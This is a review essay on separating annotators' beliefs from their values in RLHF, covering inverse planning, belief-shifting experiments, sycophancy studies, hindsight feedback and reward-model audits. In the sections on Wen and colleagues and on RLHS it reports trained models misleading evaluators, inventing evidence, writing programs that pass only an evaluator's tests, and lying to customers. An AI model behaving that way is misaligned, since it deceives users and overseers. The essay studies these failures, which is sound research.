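People make inferences like these about each other all the time. In 2009 the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum proposed that we do it by inverse planning, asking what goals would lead a sensible planner to act as the other person did. Baker and colleagues later extended this to inferring beliefs as well as goals. In one of their scenarios, a hungry student can see a Korean food truck, but a building hides a second parking space. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees a Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People watching this tend to conclude that he was hoping for a Mexican truck, though no Mexican truck appears. A Bayesian model that infers beliefs and desires together makes much the same judgement.

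The inference works because the student's tastes stay the same and the observer knows what he can see from each spot, and so knows when his beliefs change. Walking past the Korean truck shows that he thought something better might be round the corner, and turning back after seeing the Lebanese truck shows that he doesn't prefer it to the Korean one. Wiswall and Zafar separated students' beliefs from their tastes in the same way, by showing them new figures during a survey. The method would fail for the peanut shopper, because the observer wrongly assumes that she saw both packs.

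*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2015) applies inverse planning to learning what people like. An ignorant agent has false or incomplete beliefs, and an inconsistent one makes plans and later abandons them. Someone who ends up in a doughnut shop may like doughnuts best, may have thought the salad bar was closed, or may have meant to walk past and given in to temptation. The analyst models each possibility, gives it a prior probability and updates that probability with Bayes' rule as the person makes more choices. The answer therefore depends on the priors and on the analyst's list of possible mistakes. If the person's real mistake isn't on the list, the model will attribute her choices to something else.

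If the analyst knows what kind of mistake someone makes, the mistake can help show what that person values. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with two rewards beyond it. A rational person would move away from the hole whichever reward she preferred, so an analyst can't tell from her choice which one she prefers. An optimist takes the risk and goes for the reward she likes more. An analyst who knows she is an optimist can then identify her preferred reward, but an analyst who mistakes her for a careful planner may conclude that the reward is worth the danger to her.

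All these methods need people to act, so they don't work when people can't do the task themselves. Ze Gong and Yu Zhang's *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020) instead uses people's ratings of a robot's trajectories to estimate both their reward function and their beliefs about what the robot can do. This is closer to an annotator's situation. A low rating for a slow route might mean that the annotator cares a lot about speed, or that she cares only a little but thinks the robot could have gone much faster. Ratings of varied trajectories can help separate these explanations. When the ratings can't separate them, the result depends on the method's Bayesian prior.

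Listing people's mistakes is laborious, so in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues investigated whether an algorithm could learn people's biases from data. They trained neural networks to plan like simulated people with various biases, and inferred those people's rewards in the process. They judged each inferred reward function by how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by following it. This still required either some tasks with known rewards or the assumption that people plan almost perfectly. Hong and colleagues summarise the result as showing that learning biases without prior knowledge is difficult. This fits Armstrong and Mindermann's proof that behaviour alone can't separate a person's goals from her way of planning.

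### People who are still learning

Customers who hired a boat every week would soon work out the buttons, and an analyst who pooled all their crossings would mix early mistakes with later, better-informed choices. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues study what an observer can infer from someone who is still learning, when the observer sees the learner's actions but not her rewards (*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, May 2026). In one of their examples, a person tries several genres of film before she finds out that she likes thrillers best, so the mistaken belief can also be about her own tastes.

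What the observer can learn depends on how the person being observed learns. She may be a "no-regret" learner, meaning that the average amount she loses by not always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out what she likes best by assuming that it's whatever she chose last. If each reward is between 0 and 1, someone who always copied her last choice would lose at most 1 more in total than she does.

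An observer may never learn how much a person values the options she doesn't choose. If a viewer always picks thrillers, she might hate all other films or like them just as much, and her choices would be the same either way. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no algorithm can overcome this limit for no-regret learners in general. This matters once there are no thrillers left and a recommendation system has to suggest something else.

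The observer can do better if the person chooses by the softmax rule, using estimates of her own rewards that become accurate over time. She will then sometimes choose her less favoured options, and how often she does so shows how much she likes them. The observer counts how often she has chosen each option and takes logarithms. Suppose thrillers are worth 2 more to her than comedies, with β = 1. She chooses evenly between them for her first 100 films and picks thrillers 88% of the time after that. The observer would estimate the difference at 1.68 after 1,000 films and 1.96 after 10,000. The early choices affect the estimate less as she watches more films, but at a film a day, 10,000 films would take her 27 years. An observer who knew roughly when the person had stopped experimenting could ignore the first 100.

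Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer's average error shrinks towards zero in cases like this if she learns fast enough and none of her options becomes too rare. They conjecture that similar guarantees hold for other measures of the error. Their work is entirely theoretical. Hong and colleagues had earlier simulated pilots whose training stopped partway through, and found that the error in the inferred reward grew only gradually as the pilots got worse.

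Both kinds of learner eventually find out what is best for them, which requires feedback. A driver who never tries a bridge won't discover that it's open. Someone who follows bad medical advice may never find out what the alternative would have done, so her beliefs could stay wrong no matter how many of her choices the observer records.

Instead of waiting for people to learn, researchers can choose which situations to watch them in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents an algorithm that picks the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. It builds on the result that two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity in a reward function, and is designed to need as few demonstrations as possible. Reddy and colleagues, by contrast, varied known goals to learn a person's beliefs. Active IRL still requires the researcher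 to know what the person believes about each environment, so someone who isn't an expert would first need to do tasks with known goals in each one to reveal those beliefs.

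## Experiments that change what annotators believe

An experimenter can change what some annotators believe and see whether their labels change, rather than infer their beliefs from their behaviour. If the new information is given to annotators at random, the groups should start with similar values on average, so a difference in their labels must come from the information. But information can change what people care about as well as what they believe, and these experiments don't always separate the two effects.

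### What the AI will be able to do

The car on the cliff road, from the first section, is an example of a label that depends on a forecast of the AI's skill. Dandekar and colleagues turn it into a general model. As in the regret model, the annotator scores a clip by adding up the advantage of each decision. But she works out the advantages for the policy b that she expects the AI to follow, not for perfect play. Leaving out discounting,

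score of a clip = Σ [Q_b(s_t, a_t) − V_b(s_t)]

and the scores go into the logistic formula as before. Suppose a safe action is worth 0, and a risky one leads to a second decision, where the right choice earns 1 and the wrong one loses 1. An annotator who expects the AI to choose correctly more than half the time will favour the risky action. If the trained AI gets the second decision wrong 70% of the time, her label costs it 0.4 on average.

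What should she believe about the AI? Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief by its results: it is the one whose labels, on the pairs she has to compare, produce the best trained policy. If she could give unlimited labels without error, to an AI that could learn anything, she should assume perfect play. Otherwise she may do better to expect less. Nobody could calculate the ideal belief in practice, but it lets them prove a bound. If her estimate of one action's value in one state differs from the ideal by δ, then

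return of the trained policy ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

An error of δ can make her favour a worse action only if that action is worse by less than δ, so each visit to the state loses at most δ in value. Even if the AI is in that state at every step, the discounted visits add up to no more than 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), so the total loss is at most δ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9 and an error of 2, that is 20. Multiplying by the share of its discounted time that the AI spends in that state gives a tighter bound. If the share is 5%, the loss is at most 1.

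The proof assumes noiseless labels, single-step clips, and an AI that follows every label and learns each state separately. A looser bound covers noisy labels. When there are several errors, Dandekar and colleagues use the largest one in the formula, which seems safe only if the errors concern different states. For example, an annotator who overrates one action by 0.6 and underrates the alternative by 0.6 can favour the first even if it is worse by 1.

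They also ran a simulation in which a robot crosses a 7-by-7 grid to reach a goal with a reward of 200, past two cliff cells that each carry a penalty of 200. The robot moves at random with a fixed probability, which training cannot change. A simulated annotator, who has her own belief about how often the robot moves at random, labels 100 random trajectories. The table gives the average return after training.

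| Annotator thinks it slips | Never slips | Slips 10% of the time | Slips 30% | Slips 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% of the time | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

For three of the four robots, the annotator with the accurate belief gets the best result. An annotator who thinks a clumsy robot never slips teaches it to walk beside the cliffs, and it falls off. But for the robot that slips 10% of the time, believing that it never slips gives a better result than the accurate belief. For the robot that slips half the time, believing that it slips 10% of the time gives a worse result than believing it never does. Averaged over the four robots, an annotator who always assumed the robot never slips would score −0.37, slightly better than the −0.42 of one who was always right.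 These results weaken the case for making annotators' beliefs about an AI as accurate as possible, though they don't contradict the theorem, since the ideal belief is whichever one works best.

### The driving study

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real people's labels depend on what they think an AI can do. They asked participants to help improve a simulated self-driving car by comparing clips of it. Before the comparisons, they randomly assigned participants to watch a video of the car obeying the traffic laws and overtaking a slower car, a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, or no video (the control group). Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, all of legal driving. In one clip of each pair, the car saved time with a manoeuvre that would be dangerous if the car did it badly, such as overtaking. In the other, it drove cautiously.

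Of 259 participants, 146 passed the attention checks and other filters. The researchers then randomly dropped eight to leave three groups of 46, though their statistical tests didn't need equal groups. Participants who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The difference was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. Without ties, this means that a random participant from the crash group had about a 66% chance of being more cautious than a random participant from the good-driving group. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the good driving).

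The study is reasonable evidence that a vivid video can shift labels, but its two videos were opposite extremes. Ordinary annotators are more like the control group, and the study doesn't establish that informing them would change their answers. With only 46 people in each group, it doesn't rule that out either.

A bigger worry is that the researchers counted only the answers that participants gave with extreme confidence. This was a sensible way to remove rushed answers, but the videos may have affected confidence too. Someone who has just watched the car crash might still favour overtaking in some pairs, only less confidently, and the filter would then delete those answers and leave her cautious ones. The researchers call their analysis conservative, and their correction for multiple comparisons is, but it doesn't address this problem.

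The videos may also have changed values. The score for overtaking can be written as t − p × c, where t is the value of the time saved, p is the chance of a crash and c is how bad a crash would be. If people choose overtaking 60% of the time after the good video and 40% after the bad one, the scores are 0.4 and −0.4. These scores fit t = 0.8 and c = 40 in both groups if the bad video raised p from 1% to 3%. But the labels would be the same if p stayed at 1% and the bad video raised c from 40 to 120 by reminding people how awful crashes are. Asking people for the percent chance of a crash would have helped to tell these explanations apart. The researchers instead asked which skills the car should learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety. The ratings were lower after the crash video, but people may simply have been describing the crash they had just seen.

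In a much larger experiment, early impressions of an AI had no meaningful effect on how well people checked its work. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half, and both groups then checked seven more. One likely reason for the result is that participants could look up each figure in the table in front of them, so they didn't need an opinion of the AI, whereas an annotator can't look up how a car will drive after training.

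Attitudes that people already held did predict their performance. Among the 1,230 participants who had answered questions about AI a week earlier, those who liked AI more accepted more of its errors. But liking AI isn't a factual belief, and because Beck and colleagues couldn't assign attitudes at random, something else about these people may explain the difference. The third result is that participants rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the right one each time. This has little to do with beliefs and reflects a preference for less typing, which developers don't want a reward model to learn.

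### Answers that change the annotator's mind

An AI's answers can also shape what annotators believe, even if nobody intends them to. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave several language models hidden instructions to sound either authoritative or unsure. One group of crowdworkers looked for errors in the answers, and another rated their overall quality. The researchers also checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

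The crowdworkers underestimated how often answers contained factual errors, and their estimates were further off when the answers sounded assertive. They also thought hesitant answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers counted fewer, apparently because hesitant answers were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers knew what they were testing and admit their labels weren't strictly unbiased, but it's hard to see how that could produce the whole pattern.

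In another part of the study, factual errors lowered the quality ratings much less than refusals to answer did. People may not mind factual errors much, or they may not notice them. The experiment with tone supports the second explanation, because people missed errors even when finding them was their only task. This evidence isn't conclusive, though, because one group looked for errors and another rated quality. Answers that sounded more assertive also tended to get higher quality ratings (a correlation of 0.68), so a developer who trains on such ratings may produce a more confident chatbot rather than a more accurate one.

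In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge the output of two small language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They earned $3 for each correct judgement of an answer and $1.50 for each incorrect one, and they were also rewarded for judging programs accurately. They therefore had good reason to judge accurately, so we can attribute most of their errors to false beliefs rather than unusual values.

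| What the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers like those that users of a public chatbot site prefer | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Arguments that people had judged correct | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs that pass two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models hardly improved at the tasks themselves. To make the last two columns comparable, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. After RLHF, the first model invented more convincing evidence and stuck to one line of argument, where before it had sometimes switched between answers. The second model wrote tangled programs that passed every test the evaluators tried. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set,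 while the original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

The result for programs is less surprising than it looks, because Wen and colleagues designed the reward to imitate how people check programs. In their pilot study, people wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program, and a model that learns to pass simple tests will do well with people who use them. The results for questions are more worrying, because those rewards came from ordinary human judgements. Evaluators also put effort into checking both versions of the model. They used the full three minutes for answers from each, and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained one. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the model misled people far less often.

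The numbers from both studies are now out of date. Hosking's team used models such as Llama 2, and Wen and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters, which were small even then. Stronger models will make fewer errors on tasks like these, but the remaining errors may be harder to spot, so the share of wrong answers that people accept could rise or fall.

More recent experiments study sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user when the facts or the context call for correction. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot. Each person was randomly assigned either a version that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do or one that endorsed them less. Another 804 people read an invented quarrel and one reply to it. Most people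 would think the user was in the wrong in these quarrels.

| Effect of the sycophantic version (1 to 7 scales) | Invented quarrel | Real quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| How far the user was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again.

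People may give higher ratings to a reply that agrees with them because they enjoy hearing that they were right, which is a preference. Or the reply may have convinced them that they were right, which would also make it seem more accurate. The second possibility is harder for a developer to deal with, because the annotator judges the reply using a belief that the reply produced. Cheng and colleagues measured both the belief and the rating but didn't test whether the ratings would stay high if users kept their original view of the quarrel. They could have asked participants to rate the reply again after hearing the other person's side.

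### Feedback after the consequences

One way to keep an answer from influencing its own rating is to collect the rating after the annotator has seen the answer's consequences. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) does this with simulated consequences. A customer talks to a shopping chatbot and decides what to buy. A separate model then simulates the outcome, such as whether the television has the features she needs. An evaluator rates the conversation only after seeing this outcome.

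Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution and no model in the shop has it. Getting the right television is worth 1 to her, getting the wrong one −1, and buying nothing 0. An honest chatbot tells her that nothing is suitable, so she gets 0. A dishonest one tells her that a certain model has 8K and leaves her 90% sure of it. She then expects buying it to be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so an immediate rating favours the dishonest chatbot. Once she learns that the television is the wrong one, worth −1, her rating favours the honest chatbot.

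The simulation can be somewhat wrong and still penalize the lie. If it wrongly gives the television a 20% chance of having 8K, the lie is worth 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, which is still less than 0. The simulating model doesn't read the conversation, so the chatbot can't raise that 20% by lying more persuasively. But the simulation could still be wrong enough to reward the lie, for example if it gave the television a 60% chance.

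The researchers trained chatbots with both kinds of feedback. A large language model played the customer and the evaluator. Under immediate feedback, the simulated customers' ratings rose during training while the true benefit to them fell below zero. With hindsight feedback, both rose. The researchers then gave each of 200 real people a requirement and had them shop with one of the two chatbots.

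| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the customer (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

Of these experiments, this one separates beliefs from values most cleanly. The researchers told customers what to want, and those requirements stayed the same, so the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 comes from what the customers found out. Before that, they couldn't tell the good chatbot from the bad one. Their early ratings rose and fell with the true benefit when they used the chatbot that had learned from hindsight, but not when they used the other. Immediate ratings were therefore informative only when the chatbot was already fairly truthful, which is when a developer needs them least.

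However, the training labels came from a language model, so the study shows that people do better with the resulting chatbot, but not that real annotators would give equally useful labels. The drop in people's ratings suggests that real annotators might. Hindsight made no difference for customers who didn't buy, because they got no new information, so a chatbot that wrongly talked someone out of buying a good television wouldn't be marked down. Real consequences may also arrive in stages over many years, and the researchers accept that capturing these will take more elaborate simulations than theirs.

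### Questions, training and tools

A rating given after the outcome can also reward luck. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* uses the example of a lottery, where an annotator judging outcomes would rate winning above losing, but one judging decisions would rate buying the ticket as a mistake. Both kinds of judgement are useful, as long as the developer knows which one the annotator gave.

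The researchers tried three ways to control this, using a delivery game like the van experiment described earlier. They taught every participant the rules and rewards, then tried to move people towards either partial return, which ignores the future, or regret, which takes it into account.

In the first experiment, researchers displayed the partial return or the regret next to each clip, and people's choices moved significantly towards whichever number they saw. Displaying regret corrects any mistake the annotator has made about the future, but the developer needs to know the reward function to calculate it, and then the annotator is unnecessary. The researchers intended this experiment only as a proof of concept.

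In the second experiment, researchers taught people to calculate either partial return or regret, with 10 people in each group. The training worked for both quantities in the game people had trained on. In a new game with a spaceship, it still worked for partial return but not for regret, possibly because the calculation had tired them. Untrained people's choices fitted regret better than the trained group's choices fitted partial return. As in the van experiment, people seem to think about the future without being told to.

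The third and easiest intervention was to change the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" produced a small but significant shift towards partial return. Asking which path reflected better decision-making produced no significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question meant to move people towards one preference model moved them significantly towards a different one. With nine or ten people per group, these results are too fragile to support a particular wording, but they suggest that developers should test a question before using it to collect a large dataset.

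None of these methods lets an annotator check whether the president's name or the dosage in an answer is right. She needs a source or a tool for that. Wen and colleagues list several tools that researchers had proposed by 2024, including critiques written by another model, automatically generated tests, and debates between models. They note that most of this work hadn't tested the tools on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones people need help with. They tried one detector themselves, a small network that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether the program it wrote is wrong. A similar method had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write bad code, but the detector did little better than chance on a model that had learned misleading habits through RLHF.

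A fact-checking tool also gives the annotator another output to judge. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a figure, but only 31% of those they could spot only by understanding the reporting rules. If an AI fact-checker made a mistake of the second kind, annotators would probably accept it about as readily as they accepted the original AI's mistakes.

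### Informing annotators or overruling them

A developer who thinks an annotator has the facts wrong could change the label instead of running an experiment. According to Coyne, whether that's legitimate depends on the annotator's role. The first section described two of the roles he identifies, supplying evidence and having authority. In the third, which he calls extension, annotators apply the designers' own judgement to more cases than the designers have time for. OpenAI's researchers described their 2022 InstructGPT project this way, writing that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Designers can overrule annotators in this role whenever they like, about facts or values.

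For factual accuracy, though, Coyne recommends treating annotators as sources of evidence. His example is whether a chatbot has given the right dose of a medicine. He sees no reason to think that the designers know better than the annotators about this, so the designers can't discard a label just because they disagree with it. They can set it aside if better evidence contradicts it, such as a program failing its tests or a pharmacist looking up the dose, because the label matters only as evidence about the facts.

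When annotators have authority, their labels count because of who gave them. Coyne thinks a lone crowdworker doesn't have this authority, but a random or representative group might if the developer has agreed to be bound by it. The developer then can't dismiss a label as mistaken about values, because there is no independent standard for judging answers to these questions. Authority can extend even to questions with factual answers. Coyne includes the decision whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, since declining raises questions of democratic legitimacy.

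Some labels come from people who have the authority to decide but have their facts wrong, like the two residents who both voted for a bypass because they expected opposite results. Overruling them would take away a decision that belongs to them, but following their votes would give at least one of them something they don't want. A developer can avoid both problems by telling them what the bypass would do and asking again. This costs more, but it seems the right default wherever a developer claims to be following the public's values.

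Asking annotators separate questions, as Coyne recommends, may not be enough to isolate the factual part of a label, because people find it hard to judge one aspect of an answer independently of the others. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different prompt from the one on the screen. The instructions said to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request, so the mismatch should not have affected those ratings. The crowdworkers still reported more factual errors in these answers, presumably because an answer that was bad in one way seemed bad in others.

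Probabilities might work better than error ratings. Wen's evaluators said how sure they were that an output was correct, and participants in the driving study stated their preferences, but neither group did both. A developer could ask the same annotator for a probability and a preference, tell her the facts, and ask again, as Wiswall and Zafar did with students choosing a degree. That would be too slow for every label but feasible for a sample.

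Whoever informs annotators also decides what they see. Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing annotators clips of the AI's current behaviour before they start labelling, and repeating this as training goes on. They insist that the clips be a representative sample, including failures, because a developer who showed only successes could steer the labels towards the result it wanted. Coyne similarly warns that a company may advertise that annotators made the decisions while it keeps most of the control, which makes the annotators appear partly responsible for any harm.

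## Audits of preference datasets and reward models

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for study tips and mentions that people use only a tenth of their brains. One answer builds on this myth and another corrects it. An annotator who prefers the first answer may believe the myth herself, or she may know it's false and find the correction rude. Her choice affects other users only if enough annotators choose the same way, a reward model learns to score such answers highly, and training then makes the chatbot more likely to give them. Researchers have examined each of these steps, mostly by studying sycophancy, because they can see whether an answer agrees with the user but not what the annotator believed.

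### Do the labels favour agreement?

A common explanation for sycophancy is that people like being agreed with and rate answers accordingly. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found evidence for this in 2023. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), they found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

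A larger audit by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), *From Preference Data to Personalization*, complicates this explanation. It covers HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers chose the more helpful of two answers; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public voted between two models' answers; and Community Alignment, where annotators from five countries chose among four answers. In 41,783 instances where the user had made at least one claim, an AI grader judged whether each claim was valid and scored each answer from 0 (strongly challenges the user) to 6 (explicitly agrees).

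The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

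Much of the preference for agreement concerns claims that were true. This is consistent with Sharma's result, which held truthfulness fixed, but it means the overall gaps overstate the problem. Preferred answers were more likely to agree when they should have corrected the user, but only by 2.3 points in HH-RLHF, 2.0 in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. They were also less likely to challenge a user who was right, by 2.5, 4.1 and 0.7 points respectively. So some of the pressure against correcting people comes from annotators who sensibly disliked mistaken corrections.

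The brain myth is an invalid factual claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a separate figure for such claims only for American annotators in Community Alignment, where the gap was +10.1 points, compared with +3.4 for valid factual claims. These annotators leaned towards agreement more when the user was wrong, though the reverse would have been reassuring. We would expect roughly this result if they shared the users' misconceptions, but politeness would also produce it. The figure is also imprecise because its 375 comparisons come from only about 125 choices among four answers.

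The grader adds more uncertainty. In one check, it matched the majority of human labels on 92% of the items. But it flagged 42% of answers for inappropriate agreement, while one of two other AI models that graded the same answers flagged 31%. The overall gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders, so its direction is fairly secure, but I wouldn't put much weight on any one small subset of the data.

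None of these figures measures what the annotators believed. Shapira and colleagues suggest that someone might favour an answer that agrees with a false claim because she wants the user to feel supported, or because she holds the same false belief. They conjecture that if the second reason matters much, the problem should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the rater then always shares the user's misconception. The three datasets give this mixed support. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than HH-RLHF's crowdworkers did, but when a user had said something false and seemed open to correction, the gap was −3.5 points in Chatbot Arena and +6.7 in HH-RLHF. The datasets differ in so many other ways that comparing them barely tests the conjecture.

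### Labels with no stable preference behind them

Both explanations assume that the label expresses a genuine preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that it often doesn't. For example, one annotator in the PRISM dataset rated the same chatbot greeting 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

The researchers compared the ratings that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of pairs in PRISM and in 36% in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is. The researchers then classified 44 of the PRISM cases, in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They concluded that the annotator had no attitude to report in 25 cases, because the content gave no plausible reason to prefer anything. They attributed 14 to preferences the annotator had made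 up on the spot and four to confusion about the task, while one looked like a real attitude that hadn't settled.

Inconsistency in PluriHarms wasn't random, so it can't be expected to average out over many annotators as random inconsistency mostly would. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points less harmful than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

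That is a large effect, but it doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are better. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so this kind of filter could favour severe annotators over lenient ones whose views are just as real. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether filtering improves reward models.

Some of these inconsistencies may be mistakes about facts. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron while suppressing the automatic shutdown. The researchers see a preference that depends on the wording, but she may not have realised that the second request was dangerous. In that case her values would be stable, and explaining how reactors work would fix the label. An annotator who firmly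 believes the brain myth, however, will favour it every time, so a consistency filter will keep her.

### What reward models get wrong about facts

A reward model usually starts out as a language model trained on large amounts of text. Before it is trained on any labels, it may have learned from that text that the brain myth is false, or it may have picked up the myth. Developers now also get many of their labels from AI judges, which make their own mistakes. A factual error in a reward model's scores could come from any of these sources.

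*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test of reward models on 475 factual prompts. Each prompt comes with one accurate answer and three inaccurate ones, and a model passes if it scores the accurate one highest. Random guessing would pass 25% of the time. The leading models the paper lists passed between 67% and 87% of the time, so even the best of them scored an inaccurate answer highest on about one prompt in eight, though newer models may do better.

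The test is weak evidence about annotators, however. The researchers produced some of the wrong answers by telling language models to insert subtle errors. They then kept an answer only if two AI judges agreed on whether it was accurate. If both judges rated a myth as accurate, the test would penalize a reward model for scoring the true answer higher. The scores also depend on which language model the developer started from, so a low score can't be attributed to the labels alone. In the Skywork V2 series, a reward model built on Llama scored 84.6%, while one of the same size built on Qwen scored 79.9%. Malik and colleagues found in their own training experiments that the starting model affects what a reward model can do, even within one family of models.

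Shapira and colleagues come closer to testing common misconceptions. They took factual questions from several datasets, including TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often get wrong, and added a mistaken suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the answers that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average than those that corrected it.

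These reward models scored the true answer higher on most prompts, but on a large minority they would push a chatbot towards the myth. In those cases, the reward model might have learned the fact wrongly, or it might have learned it correctly and still reward agreement with the user. Scoring the same answers after deleting the user's suggestion would help distinguish these explanations. If the myth still scored higher, the reward model would have learned the fact wrongly.

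To trace the error back to annotators, a researcher could train two reward models from the same starting model, one on the original labels and one after correcting the labels that rested on factual mistakes, and compare how they score the myth. The existing audits don't include this comparison. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded labels but trained no model on them, and Shapira and colleagues scored reward models without auditing the labels used to train them.

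Replacing annotators with AI judges doesn't remove the problem. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had models revise faulty answers with and without a user's feedback on what was wrong. For cases where only the revision with feedback fixed the fault, they asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which revision was better. The faults included swapped names and reversals of cause and effect. The judge preferred the fixed answer 81% of the time when a small model wrote the revisions, but only 55% of the time when a large model did, perhaps because the faults that remained were harder to spot.

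On real conversations, the judge preferred the fixed answer in 54% of cases for the small model and 34% for the large one. These two figures are less reliable because they depend on another AI check of which answer had fixed the problem, and that check agreed only weakly with a human annotator on real conversations.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that a model judges worst where it can't solve the problem itself. When the large model acted as the judge, it was right 88% of the time on faults it could fix without help and 72% on those it could fix only with feedback. People presumably have the same difficulty. But a person may know something the model doesn't, and a developer who uses one model to check another loses that advantage.

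### Does training make the error worse?

Once a reward model favours the wrong answer, training can turn an occasional mistake into a habit. Shapira and colleagues work out when this happens. If training finds the best possible trade-off between scoring highly and staying close to the original model, the new probability of answer y to prompt x is

π_new(y | x) = π_old(y | x) × exp(b × r(x, y)) / Z

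Here r is the reward model's score, and b says how hard the training pushes (a weaker penalty means a larger b). Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every answer becomes more or less likely according to its score, so a kind of behaviour becomes more common if the answers that show it tend to have large values of exp(b × r). This is their first theorem. For agreement with a false claim, it gives

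change in agreement rate = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where p is the original agreement rate, M₁ is the average of exp(b × r) over agreeing answers, and M₀ is the same average over corrections.

Suppose the original chatbot agrees with the brain myth 20% of the time, and every answer that agrees scores 1 point higher than a correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 1 means annotators choose the agreeing answer over a correction 73% of the time.

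| Strength of training (b) | Chatbot that first agreed 20% of the time | Chatbot that first agreed 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 40% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 65% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 83% | 2.0% |

The second chatbot barely changes, because it hardly ever produces the answer that the reward model favours. A model is therefore fairly safe from this kind of damage on questions it almost always answers correctly, and most at risk on those where its answers already varied.

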